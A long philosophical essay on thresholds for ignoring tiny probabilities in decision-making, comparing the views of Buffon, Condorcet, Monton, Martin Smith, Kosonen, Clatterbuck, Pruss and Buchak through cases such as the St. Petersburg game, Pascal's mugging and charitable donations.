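It may seem strange that a person's duties depend on events in distant galaxies that they can't affect. An agent who learned more about those galaxies might become free to turn down a gamble that had been compulsory. Tarsney grants that this looks implausible at first but defends it. Barrett reports a result by Jeffrey Sanford Russell that makes the objection less damaging. If value has no upper limit, nobody can consistently accept stochastic dominance and also hold that the unaffected background never matters to which option is better.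 Fanatics face this problem too. Still, Barrett prefers to look only at the difference an option makes, and people who accept that approach will see no reason to let the background set a threshold.

### How much explanation an outcome would need

Martin Smith thinks the size of a probability is the wrong guide to which risks an agent may ignore. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, even though the drive carries a small risk of killing someone. The same people would refuse to get the painkillers by entering an innocent stranger in a lottery where one ticket means death, even if the lottery had so many tickets that it was less likely than the drive to kill anyone.

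Smith explains the difference by how normal the two deaths would be. If someone died on the drive, there would have to be some explanation, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness. If the marked ticket came up, there would be nothing to explain, since one ticket had to come up and it could as easily be that one as any other. His rule has four parts:

1. Give each possible state of the world a rank for abnormality, according to how much explanation it would need in light of the agent's evidence. The most normal states get 0, the next most normal get 1, and so on.
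2. Give "A or B" the lower of the two ranks, because explaining either one is enough.
3. Set a level t. Any state with a rank above t is a *de minimis* risk.
4. The agent may drop those states, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and maximise expected utility. The agent may also keep every state and maximise expected utility in the ordinary way.

Under this rule, no lottery ticket's winning can be abnormal. Some ticket must win, so "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or …" has rank 0. By the second part of the rule, the lowest rank among the tickets is then also 0, and since the tickets are all equally normal, they all have rank 0. By contrast, a stranger's claim that he will start a nuclear war unless he gets a wallet would take a great deal of explaining if it were true, so an agent may ignore it however many lives are at stake.

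The same reasoning causes a problem with the St. Petersburg game. Fifty tails in a row from a fair coin needs no more explanation than any other sequence of fifty flips. If so, an agent who follows Smith's rule can't ignore any of the game's enormous prizes and must still assign the game infinite expected utility. The rule deals with muggers but doesn't solve the puzzle that led Bernoulli to discount small probabilities.

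Smith himself raises a problem about a damaged building. Twenty supports hold up the roof, which will collapse if any one fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so the failure of any particular one would be abnormal. By the second part of the rule, "at least one fails" is no more normal than the failure of the most failure-prone support, so someone thinking of moving in may be allowed to ignore that possibility. But if each support had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the roof would have an 18% chance of collapsing. Smith notes that a stricter t would avoid this, but that adjusting t just for such cases looks ad hoc, and he leaves the problem open.

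What people may ignore depends on their evidence. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Martin Smith considers someone who is booking a trip and wonders whether they have early Lyme disease, which can be symptomless. If the traveller has no symptoms and no known tick bite, having the disease would require a lot of explanation, and they may ignore the possibility. If they find a bite, it would require much less explanation, and they might have to consider it. Two travellers with the same threshold t can therefore differ in what they are allowed to ignore.

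Smith was replying to Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson, who object to thresholds of every kind. In *Against the de minimis principle*, they argue that a threshold will either require people to ignore things they shouldn't, such as the sure death of a person, or be unusable by people with ordinary limits on their time and information. They also think that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks. Smith disagrees, and thinks that a shopper may choose between two routes to the shops by distance and price alone, even if one route carries a slightly higher chance of hitting a diplomat's car and so, indirectly, of starting a nuclear war.

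Nothing in the theory determines t, which is a threshold for ranks of abnormality rather than probabilities. If a traffic jam has rank 1 and a breakdown has rank 2, a bus passenger with t = 1 may ignore the breakdown and a passenger with t = 2 may not. Smith doesn't see this kind of gap as a problem. When he discusses probability thresholds, he treats the threshold as an input to the theory, which people can set by considering which preferences seem rational in particular cases. If two people with the same evidence could reasonably set t differently, Monton's question about who decides would also arise for ranks.

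The table compares these views with Monton's.

| View | What fixes the threshold | May two agents differ? | May an agent choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett's vague threshold | The boundary of "negligible", which has no exact value | No, the same blurred boundary applies to everyone | Not on the strength of vagueness alone |
| Sotala's lifetime threshold | R divided by the number of such chances in a lifetime | Yes, if they will face different numbers of chances | Only if they may choose R |
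| Tarsney's background uncertainty | The agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world, and the value of the safer option | Yes, if their uncertainty differs | Not the cut-off, but below it they may take or refuse the long shot |
| Martin Smith's abnormality rule | The level t, applied to the agent's evidence | Yes, if their evidence differs | They may ignore or consider states above t, but the theory does not settle whether they may choose t |
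| Monton's permissivism | The agent's own decision, within reason | Yes | Yes |

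## What different thresholds imply, and how wide the permissible range can be

Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 is 200 billion times as high as Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion. Switching from one to the other changes the value of a St. Petersburg game by less than a factor of four, but it can reverse a choice between saving some lives for certain and taking a small chance of saving far more.

### The eighteenth-century figures

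Buffon treated every chance of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. He explained why in a 1777 work, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translate in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. He thought that the fear of death affects people more than any other fear, so if a chance of dying is too small to worry a healthy man, any other hope or fear with the same probability should count for nothing. He based the threshold on his mortality tables, which gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 also came from daily risks of death.

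Daniel Bernoulli liked Buffon's method but thought it led to a lower threshold. In a letter of March 1762, he pointed out that the mortality tables include people who are already ill, and that these people do fear death. A healthy man's risk must therefore be lower than the tables show, so he suggested 1 in 100,000. Buffon conceded that the odds might be a little longer than 10,000 to 1, but saw little need to go as far as 100,000. He added that the difference, although very large, did not affect his main conclusions.

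The threshold this method gives also depends on the period chosen. A man who isn't afraid of dying today isn't afraid of dying in the next hour either, a chance of about 1 in 245,000. He probably isn't afraid of dying this week, a chance of about 1 in 1,500. Buffon's reasoning about fear gives no grounds for choosing a day over an hour or a week.

### What the St. Petersburg game is worth

Each possible length of a St. Petersburg game adds exactly one unit to its expected utility. An agent who discounts outcome by outcome keeps only the lengths of n flips for which the probability, 1/2^n, is at least ε. The value of the game is therefore the number of flips that pass this test, which is log₂(1/ε) rounded down. (Rescaling the remaining probabilities adds less than 0.002 units.)

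Under Buffon's threshold, the 1 in 8,192 chance of a first head on flip 13 is just high enough to count, but the 1 in 16,384 chance on flip 14 is too low, so the game is worth 13 units. The last flip that counts is the 17th under Condorcet's threshold, with a chance of 1 in 131,072, and the 50th under Monton's.

| Threshold | Value, outcome by outcome | Value, tails removed | Chance of a profit at one unit below the outcome-by-outcome value |
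|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 13.4 | 1 in 8 |
| Daniel Bernoulli, 1 in 100,000 | 16 | 16.7 | 1 in 8 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 17 | 17.2 | 1 in 16 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 | 50.9 | 1 in 32 |

Raising the price by one unit halves ε, so we can infer very little about the threshold from intuitions about a fair price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many commentators agree with the philosopher Ian Hacking that few people would pay even $25 to play. If a dollar is worth one unit, a price of $25 corresponds to a threshold of about 1 in 34 million, and a price of $20 to about 1 in a million. These thresholds differ by a factor of 32, but hardly anyone has an intuition sharp enough to tell the two prices apart.

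A price of about $25 might not come from a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that it also follows if nobody can get more than about 16 million units of utility from a prize, or if the players assume that somebody will stop the game after 25 flips. A person who would pay at most $25 could hold any of these views without having thought about which one.

Playing the game is no more informative. Buffon had a child play it 2,048 times, with prizes half as large as those used here. The average payout was 4.91 écus, or about 10 units, and no game had more than eight tails before the first head. A single game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of lasting at least 14 flips, the point at which Buffon's threshold begins to matter, so 2,048 games have only about a 22% chance of including one that long.

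### Gambles with lives

The thresholds matter much more when an agent has to accept or reject a single long shot. Suppose followers of Buffon, Condorcet and Monton can each save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^15 lives, which has an expected value of 100,000 lives. The followers of Buffon and Condorcet ignore the chance and save the 1,000. Monton's follower takes the gamble, because 10^-10 is 200,000 times Monton's threshold. Using a discount function that falls smoothly to zero makes almost no difference at that distance from the threshold.

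| Alternative to saving 1,000 lives for certain | Expected lives saved | Buffon's follower | Condorcet's follower | Monton's follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 chance of saving 10^9 lives | 10,000 | Saves 1,000 | Gambles | Gambles |
| 10^-10 chance of saving 10^15 lives | 100,000 | Saves 1,000 | Saves 1,000 | Gambles |
| 10^-18 chance of saving 10^27 lives | 1 billion | Saves 1,000 | Saves 1,000 | Saves 1,000 |

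If Monton's follower faces the middle choice a million times and gambles every time, he gives up a billion lives he could have saved for certain. The chance that even one gamble succeeds is 1 in 10,000. This looks very much like the behaviour Monton criticises in expected utility maximisers, who very probably end up with much less than they could have had.

Buffon's follower has the opposite problem. He would rather save one person for certain than take a 1 in 10,001 chance of saving all eight billion people on Earth, although the gamble saves about 800,000 people in expectation. That probability doesn't seem small enough to ignore when so much is at stake.

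### A $4,000 donation

Real donors face choices with similar probabilities. Kosonen compares ways of spending $10,000, using estimates by Greaves and MacAskill. Donating the money to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria saves about 2.5 lives, at a little over $4,000 each. The money could instead go towards reducing the risk of human extinction.

One way to do that is to prevent pandemics. Kosonen puts the chance that a pandemic will wipe out humanity in the next century at about 1 in 22,000, and assumes that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by at least 1%. A donation of $10,000 is a 25-millionth of that sum, so it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 50 trillion. A donation of $4,000 lowers it by about 1 in 125 trillion, which is 16 times Monton's threshold but less than a 12-billionth of Buffon's.

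Spending the $4,000 on pandemic prevention does as much good in expectation as saving one life with bednets if the future contains about 125 trillion people. Humanity would reach that number in roughly 900,000 years, with a population of 11 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years. Followers of Monton who expect humanity to last longer than that should give to pandemic prevention. Followers of Buffon and Condorcet should buy bednets however long they expect humanity to last.

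Kosonen also gives figures for detecting asteroids and for AI safety (here, work to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced AI). The table extends these figures to show the smallest donation each agent would count, assuming every dollar does as much as the one before.

| Cause | Reduction in risk from $10,000 | Monton's follower | Condorcet's follower | Buffon's follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 5 cents | About $700 million | $10 billion |
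| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | $250 | Over $3 trillion | No amount |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | About $165,000 | No amount | No amount |

Someone who adopts Buffon's threshold should give nothing to prevent a 1 in 22,000 chance that a pandemic kills everyone, because even removing the whole risk would make too small a difference to count. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the threshold.

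The table depends on the estimates as well as the thresholds. Kosonen cites estimates for an extinction-level pandemic within a century that run from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Followers of Buffon and Condorcet would ignore the risk at the low end and take it very seriously at the high end, so they might learn more from a better estimate than from further thought about ε.

These comparisons also assume that the agent applies the threshold to the difference a donation makes, as Barrett prefers. An agent who instead removes the tails from the whole range of possible futures may get a different answer. Kosonen points out that extinction in the near future isn't an extreme outcome if the chance of something worse and the chance of something better are both above ε. It then lies between the tails, so the agent keeps it however improbable it is. On this version of the rule, all three agents might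 count even the smallest donation, and their thresholds wouldn't affect the choice.

### How high a threshold can be

According to Kosonen, Monton would reject a threshold of 1/2 as irrational and an astronomically small one as unreasonable, which leaves a wide range between them.

Everyday dangers lower the upper limit on permissible thresholds. A 500-mile drive carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, as does a 35-mile bicycle ride, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. If cyclists judge each ride separately, a follower of Buffon has no reason to wear a helmet on any ride shorter than 3,500 miles, and a follower of Condorcet has no reason to wear one on any ride shorter than about 240 miles. An agent who wants to count the danger of a single 35-mile ride needs a threshold no higher than one in a million.

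An agent who groups a lifetime of car trips together can have a much higher threshold, because the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. The upper limit could therefore be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, depending on how agents should group their choices. Buffon's threshold is far too high unless they should group a lifetime of trips.

Buffon considered a similar objection, that someone who accepts a large deposit from a friend writes a note about it the same day, as if he might die overnight. Buffon replied that the man writes it out of honesty, for his friend's peace of mind, and not because he fears death. But if the chance of sudden death counted for nothing, the friend would have no reason to be uneasy. Worrying about a 1 in 10,000 risk wouldn't help, and that may be the only reason people don't fear it. They still guard against it when doing so takes only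 a minute and a sheet of paper.

A high threshold also makes an agent indifferent to large improvements in safety. Barrington (2022) discusses this in *Deontological decision theory* as probability insensitivity and value insensitivity. Suppose a follower of Buffon faces a 1 in 11,000 risk of a disaster that would kill a million people. He will not pay a penny to reduce the risk to 1 in 11 billion, or to reduce the number of deaths from a million to just one. Everyone who discounts small probabilities is indifferent in this way below some point, but Monton's threshold is so low that this seldom matters.

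*Some thoughts on fanaticism* calls 10^-5 implausibly high for a threshold. That judgement would exclude Buffon's threshold but narrowly allow Condorcet's, which is about 0.7 × 10^-5. Anyone who thinks a seatbelt is worth wearing on a single long drive, even for someone who will never drive again, has to exclude Condorcet's as well.

### How low a threshold can be

Monton's threshold is only just high enough to protect Pascal from the mugger. If Pascal had given the mugger a 10^-15 chance of keeping his word, instead of 10^-16, he would have had to pay under Monton's threshold. Nobody can estimate the probability of magic precisely enough to distinguish between these two figures. An agent who wants to be confident of refusing muggers therefore needs a threshold well above any probability they might sensibly give to such a promise.

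Kosonen retells a more modest mugging invented by Balfour. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says that the brewery that makes a certain ale is also developing vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. The stranger adds that if Pascal maximises expected utility, he will have to spend his whole life working out which of his actions is least likely to destroy humanity.

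Pascal might still face that task under Monton's threshold. On Kosonen's figures, giving $2 to AI safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 50 trillion, which is 40 times Monton's threshold. If humanity lasts another million years, there will be about 140 trillion future people, so the $2 would save nearly three lives in expectation. Anyone who adopts Monton's threshold has to weigh that benefit against buying each drink. Some people will find this absurd and want a higher threshold. Others will reply that the estimate for AI safety rests on much better evidence than a stranger's story, and that $2 is a low price for saving three lives.

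Suppose single journeys set the upper limit at one in a million and Bostrom's mugger sets the lower limit at 10^-16. The permissible range then covers ten orders of magnitude, and the St. Petersburg game can be worth anything from 19 to 53 units. Either limit might be arbitrary, but even if both are off by a factor of a hundred, the range still covers at least six orders of magnitude. The chance that the $4,000 donation to pandemic prevention makes a difference falls inside the original range, so two donors could agree about every probability and the value of every life, give to different causes, and both be rational. Narrowing the range enough to rule one of them out would require judging which donation is reasonable, which is what they disagree about.

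### Beckstead and Thomas's objection

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no threshold excludes all and only the objectionable long shots. Suppose ε is 0.00001. The agent ignores any chance at or below that, but will give up any sure good, however large, for a 0.000011 chance of a big enough prize. That gamble seems hardly less objectionable than one at 0.00001, which the agent would refuse. Raising ε to 0.000011 would exclude it, but the agent would still accept a similar gamble at 0.000012.

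They allow that a vague threshold might reduce the problem, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. Barrett builds on this to reply that if the boundary of "negligible" is vague, people should find gambles far from it easy to judge and gambles near it hard. A slightly smaller chance of a much greater good should seem clearly better when both chances are obviously large enough to matter. An obviously negligible chance should never seem better than one that obviously matters. Barrett thinks intuitions fit this pattern, and that discounters need only point to some probabilities that are clearly low enough to neglect.

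This works well for gambles with similar probabilities, such as 0.00001 and 0.000011, but ignoring the same probability can be sensible in one choice and objectionable in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that it is rational to refuse to stake life savings of $100,000 on a one-in-a-million chance, no matter how large the prize. That may be only because extra money is worth less the more one has, but refusing still seems sensible when the stake is the rest of a healthy person's life and the prize is a vastly longer life. Yet it also seems sensible to wear a seatbelt on a 500-mile drive, which also involves a one-in-a-million chance.

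An agent with a threshold above one in a million refuses the gamble and has no reason to wear the seatbelt. An agent with a lower threshold wears the seatbelt and accepts the gamble if the prize is large enough. Making the threshold vague doesn't explain how an agent could wear the seatbelt but refuse the gamble. Grouping journeys together explains wearing the seatbelt, but it doesn't explain a precaution taken only once.

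The cases seem to differ in how much the agent has to give up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly observes that wearing a seatbelt requires almost no sacrifice, whereas fanaticism can require a sacrifice of any size. A threshold depends only on probability, so it can't reflect this difference.

Discounters can reply that people who avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on value must also accept some strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory according to which the past was terrible. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the accepted history is true. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If a good past has already brought the world very close to the limit, the first policy adds almost no value. The second might then be better, even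 though it almost certainly helps nobody.

### Where people stop attending to small risks

Buffon and Condorcet both relied on what sensible people ignore in practice. But research on how people treat unlikely events doesn't point to any common probability at which they stop paying attention to risks. If it did, this might help to narrow the permissible range.

*High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, describes widespread neglect of these risks. Homeowners in flood-prone areas often go without insurance, and farmers will pay little for protection against extreme weather. Attitudes also vary by role, with building owners giving less weight to earthquake protection than engineers do. But after a catastrophe, vivid images often lead people to overestimate the risk of another. The same person may therefore prepare too little before a disaster and overreact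 afterward, even if the probability of a disaster has hardly changed.

How people learn about a risk also affects how much weight they give it. According to *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making*, people who make a single choice from a description tend to give unlikely events too much weight, which may be why they buy lottery tickets and insurance. In experiments where people choose repeatedly and see the results, they tend to give unlikely events too little weight and act as if "it won't happen to me". This would help explain why most Western countries make car insurance compulsory.

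Arithmetic accounts for part of the difference. Someone who takes a 1 in 100 risk 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing anything go wrong, and may conclude that the risk isn't real. Almost nobody has direct experience of the bad outcome of a one-in-a-million risk.

People differ even when they face the same gambles. *Risk Attitude in the DuLong Minority Ethnicity of China* describes an experiment in which 37 people chose among gambles with low probabilities of gains and losses. The largest group, 17 people (45.9%), took risks to win money and avoided risks of losing it, as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predicts, while the other 20 did not follow this pattern. But the gambles involved probabilities far larger than Monton's, and 18 people showed the same pattern with moderate probabilities, so the results may have little to do with how people treat remote chances.

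According to Hey and colleagues, subjects in experiments on the St. Petersburg game behave as if they neglect its very small probabilities. Yet some people routinely play lotteries, where the chance of a large prize is also very small. Someone who did both would be ignoring very small probabilities in one game but not in the other.

None of this shows which thresholds are rational. A homeowner without flood insurance may never have thought about floods, may think the premium is too high, or may expect the government to pay for the damage. The homeowner is applying a threshold only if they considered the chance of a flood and ignored it because it was too small. Neglect caused by ignorance doesn't support a rule about probabilities that an agent already knows.

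Even a deliberate threshold could be a mistake. If a person ignores a 1 in 1,000 risk after years without an accident but insures against the same risk after reading a leaflet, the difference comes from how they learned about the risk, which is not a good reason to change a threshold. If building owners ignore a chance of an earthquake that engineers take seriously, both groups might be within the permissible range, or the owners might be wrong.

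## The charge that a chosen threshold is arbitrary

On Monton's view, two donors can rationally support different causes just because they have adopted different thresholds. Critics call such a threshold arbitrary, which may mean any of four things:

1. Nothing favours the chosen number over a slightly higher or lower one.
2. A principle of rationality shouldn't change abruptly at some point on the scale of probabilities.
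3. An agent who may choose the number can choose whichever one gives the conclusion they want.
4. If only some thresholds are permissible, the limits of the permissible range are as arbitrary as a single correct threshold would be.

Letting agents choose helps with the first complaint, does nothing about the second and creates the third.

### No reason to prefer a number to its neighbours

In *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written for Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck points out that "arbitrary" sometimes means only that a threshold varies between people or contexts. She doesn't think this variation is much of a problem, because decision theory is about how agents get what they want, and different agents want different things. The charge is more serious if a person can't give any reason, even a personal one, for choosing a threshold of 1 in a billion rather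 than 1 in 10 billion.

Monton answers this charge by working backwards from cases. He is willing to pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game, counting each dollar as one unit of utility, and infers his threshold from that price. This gives him a reason for his threshold, although Clatterbuck would like to hear more about why he has that intuition about the price.

People often choose between nearly identical options without a reason. Someone who decides to leave for the airport two hours before a flight can't explain why it shouldn't be two hours and one minute, and nobody thinks the decision irrational. They had a reason to leave at about that time, but not at that exact minute. An agent can likewise choose a threshold of 1 in a billion over one of 1 in 1.1 billion without a reason, because very few decisions involve a probability between the two. But an agent choosing between Monton's threshold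 and Buffon's 1 in 10,000 ought to have some reason, because so many decisions depend on the choice.

Pruss (2017), in *Natural Law decision theory*, explains why expected utility theory avoids the charge of arbitrariness. Suppose somebody can gain a chance of future bliss by sitting in an uncomfortable chair for an hour. An expected utility maximiser multiplies the probability of the bliss by its utility and uses the result to decide whether to sit down. Anyone who ignores small chances also needs a cut-off. Pruss finds it hard to believe that a necessary principle of rationality puts the cut-off at, say, exactly π × 10^-9, just as it is hard to believe that the constants in the laws of physics could not have been different.

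Pruss believes that people who don't discount tiny chances are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. One reader of his post suggests that the threshold might be derived by finding where this argument stops working. But if the bets are on St. Petersburg games, as another reader's comment suggests, any threshold above zero gives the games a finite value and seems to block the argument. This method would then rule out a threshold of zero without favouring any other.

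### An abrupt change in the rules

Clatterbuck illustrates the second complaint with a choice between two missile launchers that cost the same and might deflect an asteroid. An agent who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million prefers a 0.5 chance of success to a 0.49 chance, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to 1 in 200,000. But the agent is indifferent between 1 in a billion and 1 in 2 billion, although one launcher is still twice as likely to save everyone.

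A tiebreaker that compares ordinary expected utilities, like the one in tail discounting, restores the right preference between the launchers. Clatterbuck finds this puzzling too. If the agent can tell the two tiny probabilities apart and cares about the difference when choosing between launchers, why should the agent ignore those probabilities when deciding whether to buy a launcher at all?

She compares the threshold to a law of nature that changes in any region smaller than a breadbox. Matter does behave differently at very small scales, as a defender of discounting might reply, but physicists can explain why. Nobody has explained why the rules of rational choice should change at a particular probability.

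Monton's thought that people only live once offers a partial explanation. A possibility that will almost certainly never be realised makes almost no difference to how a life is likely to go. But that difference shrinks as the probability falls, which suggests that small chances should gradually lose influence. This doesn't explain why chances below a certain point should have none.

In a comment on his own post, Pruss concedes that two equally good options don't always stay equally good when both probabilities are reduced by the same factor, odd as that seems. Suppose that a 1 in 10,000 chance of B is exactly as good as A for certain. Making both probabilities 10,000 times smaller leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of A and a 1 in 100 million chance of B. An agent with a threshold of one in a million ignores the chance of B altogether, so the two options are no longer equally good for that agent.

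A vague threshold makes the change hard to locate, and a smooth discount function makes it less sudden, but neither removes it. Anyone who accepts that "better than" is transitive can avoid fanaticism only by refusing one of the devil's swaps in Beckstead and Thomas's story. Avoiding fanaticism therefore means accepting this kind of discontinuity, which is no greater a problem for people who choose their own thresholds than for people who think there is one correct threshold.

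### Choosing a threshold for its conclusion

The third complaint applies only to thresholds that agents may choose. On the estimates discussed earlier, a $4,000 donation to pandemic prevention lowers the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 125 trillion. A donor who would rather keep the money can adopt a threshold of 1 in 10 trillion and ignore that reduction, without disputing the estimates or the value of future lives.

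According to Clatterbuck, Monton thinks each person's threshold should stay the same from one context to another, which is a partial safeguard against choosing one for convenience. The donor must therefore use 1 in 10 trillion for everything. This rule would deter someone from adopting Buffon's threshold to ignore a 1 in 22,000 chance of an extinction-level pandemic, since they would have to ignore many everyday dangers too. But hardly any everyday decision depends on a probability near 1 in 10 trillion, so the donor's convenient choice has almost no effect on the rest of their life.

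Clatterbuck compares a threshold for ignoring outcomes to the significance level in a statistical test. Scientists reject a hypothesis if it made the observed result too improbable, often using a level of 5%, and they accept that they will sometimes reject true hypotheses. The level is a convention, but scientists are supposed to choose it before looking at the data, and they usually use the same level as others in their field. A permissivist can't require everyone to use the same threshold, but could still require agents to settle on one by thinking about other cases before they apply it to the one in dispute.

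This would stop the crudest abuses, but donors would still have plenty of freedom to pick a convenient threshold. Suppose a donor first has to decide what the St. Petersburg game is worth. If they would pay at most 45 units, their threshold is high enough to ignore the effect of the $4,000 donation, but if they would pay 47, it is low enough to count it. Few people could say which price is closer to their own view, and someone who stood to save $4,000 would have a motive to choose the lower one.

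### The limits of the permissible range

Pruss considers letting each individual choose the cut-off, but finds that the same problem arises for the limits on that choice, which also need explaining. There must be limits, because someone who refuses to sit in an uncomfortable chair for an hour in exchange for a 45% chance of 1,000 years of bliss is irrational. Pruss uses 45% to show that the upper limit isn't 1/2, which might have seemed a natural place for it.

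According to Pruss, making the threshold vague doesn't avoid the charge of arbitrariness. If thresholds become gradually less reasonable as they rise, they still do so at a particular rate, and that rate could as easily have been different.

Pruss's own answer comes from natural law theory, which bases norms on the nature of the beings they apply to. He compares the cut-off to the chemical composition of water. Water must have two hydrogen atoms in each molecule, because anything without them would not be water, but there could have been a similar liquid with a different composition. Likewise, human beings could not have had different norms for risk, but there could have been creatures rather like humans who did. One commenter appeals instead to human minds, arguing that what is rational depends on an agent's preferences and that there are limits to how different a mind can be and still be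 human.

Both proposals describe what kind of fact would explain the limits, but they don't help us work out where the limits are. They also give no special support to permissivism. If human nature can set the upper and lower limits of a range, it could presumably set a single threshold for all humans instead.

A permissivist can give a less ambitious reply. Ruinous gambles and everyday dangers give reasons to limit which thresholds are permissible, without determining exactly where the limits are. But the exact limits matter less than the exact value of a single correct threshold would. If the upper limit is wrong by a factor of ten, the mistake affects only people whose thresholds are near it, whereas the same mistake about a single threshold would affect everybody.

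### Attitudes to risk

Permissivists can also reply that rationality already leaves many such matters to the agent. Nobody has to justify their exact degree of caution or impatience. If that arbitrariness is acceptable, perhaps a chosen ε is too.

Caution is the closest comparison. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes Bob, who enjoys a second $50 as much as the first but would rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Expected utility theory can explain this preference only by supposing that the second $50 is worth less to him, which is false. Buchak thinks Bob cares more about guaranteeing himself something than about possibly getting more, and that this is a rational way to pursue money.

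Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a risk function, r, to the usual utilities and probabilities. For a gamble that gives a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise, the formula is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The agent starts with the worse outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). The function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as p rises. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and each dollar is worth one unit, the coin toss is worth $0 + 0.25 × $100 = $25, so Bob would take a sure $30 over it.

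With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4 is worth 1 + (1/4 × 1) + (1/16 × 2), or about $1.38, compared with an expected value of $2.

Buchak leaves the risk function to the agent because it represents neither a belief nor a desire. Two people can agree on how likely and how good each outcome is, yet differ on whether to secure a decent minimum or try for something better. She argues that rationality doesn't require one answer, just as it doesn't require everyone to have the same utilities.

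Tail discounting turns out to be a special case of this theory, apart from its tiebreaker. It uses the risk function

- r(p) = 0 if p is at most ε,
- r(p) = (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε) if p is between ε and 1 − ε,
- r(p) = 1 if p is at least 1 − ε.

This function starts at 0, ends at 1 and never falls, so it meets the conditions above. Anyone who lets agents adopt any risk function that meets them already lets agents choose ε. This is the best argument that a personal threshold is no more arbitrary than a personal attitude to risk.

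But Buchak also considers a stricter condition, that r must always rise when p does. This ensures that a better chance of a good outcome always makes a gamble better, which is very plausible. No threshold can meet this condition, because r stays at 0 from p = 0 to p = ε. The tiebreaker gives discounters most of what the condition would ensure, but it requires them to add a second rule.

The flat part of the function also makes a practical difference. An agent with r(p) = p² gives Pascal's mugger, whose chance of delivering is 10^-16, a weight of only 10^-32. The agent keeps a wallet worth one unit when the mugger offers 10^18 units, but hands it over for anything above 10^32. A slightly more cautious agent, with an exponent of 2.01, requires a prize about 45% bigger. An agent whose threshold is above 10^-16 keeps the wallet however big the prize is.

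A small change in Bob's attitude to risk therefore changes how much he wants in return for taking a chance, whereas a small change in ε can determine whether he would take it for any reward at all. Refusing a chance whatever the reward seems to need more justification than demanding a large reward, so the comparison with ordinary caution only partly answers the charge. But Buchak's basic conditions also cover people who judge every gamble solely by its worst outcome, and who therefore ignore even a 0.999 chance of something better. If people that cautious can be rational, it is hard to see why someone who ignores only chances below one in a billion can't be.

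### Impatience

Most people would rather have good things sooner than later. The philosopher Craig Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, describes the usual view of this preference among economists and many philosophers. It allows people to discount the future as steeply as they like, provided that they do so at a constant rate. If a doughnut tomorrow is worth half as much to someone as a doughnut today, one the day after tomorrow must be worth a quarter as much. In general, a good that is t periods away gets the weight

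D(t) = δ^t,

where δ is the weight it would get if it were one period away.

On the standard view, nobody has to defend choosing 0.5 for δ instead of 0.49, but people can be criticised for inconsistency. Suppose someone halves the value of anything a week away but doesn't discount it further for longer delays. They prefer $100 now to $110 in a week, which is worth only $55 to them. But when both payments are a week further off, they value the $100 at $50 and the $110 at $55, so they prefer to wait. A week later they will change their minds. The economist Robert Strotz argued in 1955 that only a constant rate prevents such reversals, which other people might exploit.

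A constant discount rate supports permissivism less than it first appears to. Agents may seem free to choose any rate as long as they apply it consistently, but a constant rate never reduces the weight of a future good to zero. Someone who halves the value of a good for every week of delay gives a good a year away a weight of about 1 in 4.5 quadrillion. That is smaller than Monton's threshold, yet a large enough good next year can still outweigh a treat today.

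A closer counterpart to ε would be a time horizon beyond which nothing counts. Someone who ignored everything more than 30 years away wouldn't pay a penny today to prevent a month of agony due to start in 30 years and a day, but by the day after tomorrow they would pay a great deal. This is unacceptable on the standard view, which requires a constant discount rate. So on that view, people can choose their discount rate but not a cut-off.

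Callender rejects the standard view and thinks it is often rational to discount the future at a rate that isn't constant. He thinks the best case for the standard view combines Strotz's result with an assumption that discounting should not be arbitrary, and he finds that case deeply flawed. He also notes that Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, offered no argument that people ought to follow it and drew attention to the "arbitrariness" of its assumptions.

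If Callender is right that rationality doesn't require agents to treat all periods of time alike, it is a little easier to believe that they needn't treat all probabilities alike. But he suggests thinking about distance in time as people think about distance in space. Nobody discounts cakes at a personal rate per mile. Distance matters for different reasons in different cases, perhaps because the cake will go stale or the journey is dull. If small probabilities were like this, an agent would sometimes have good reasons to ignore them, but those reasons would not support a single threshold for every decision.

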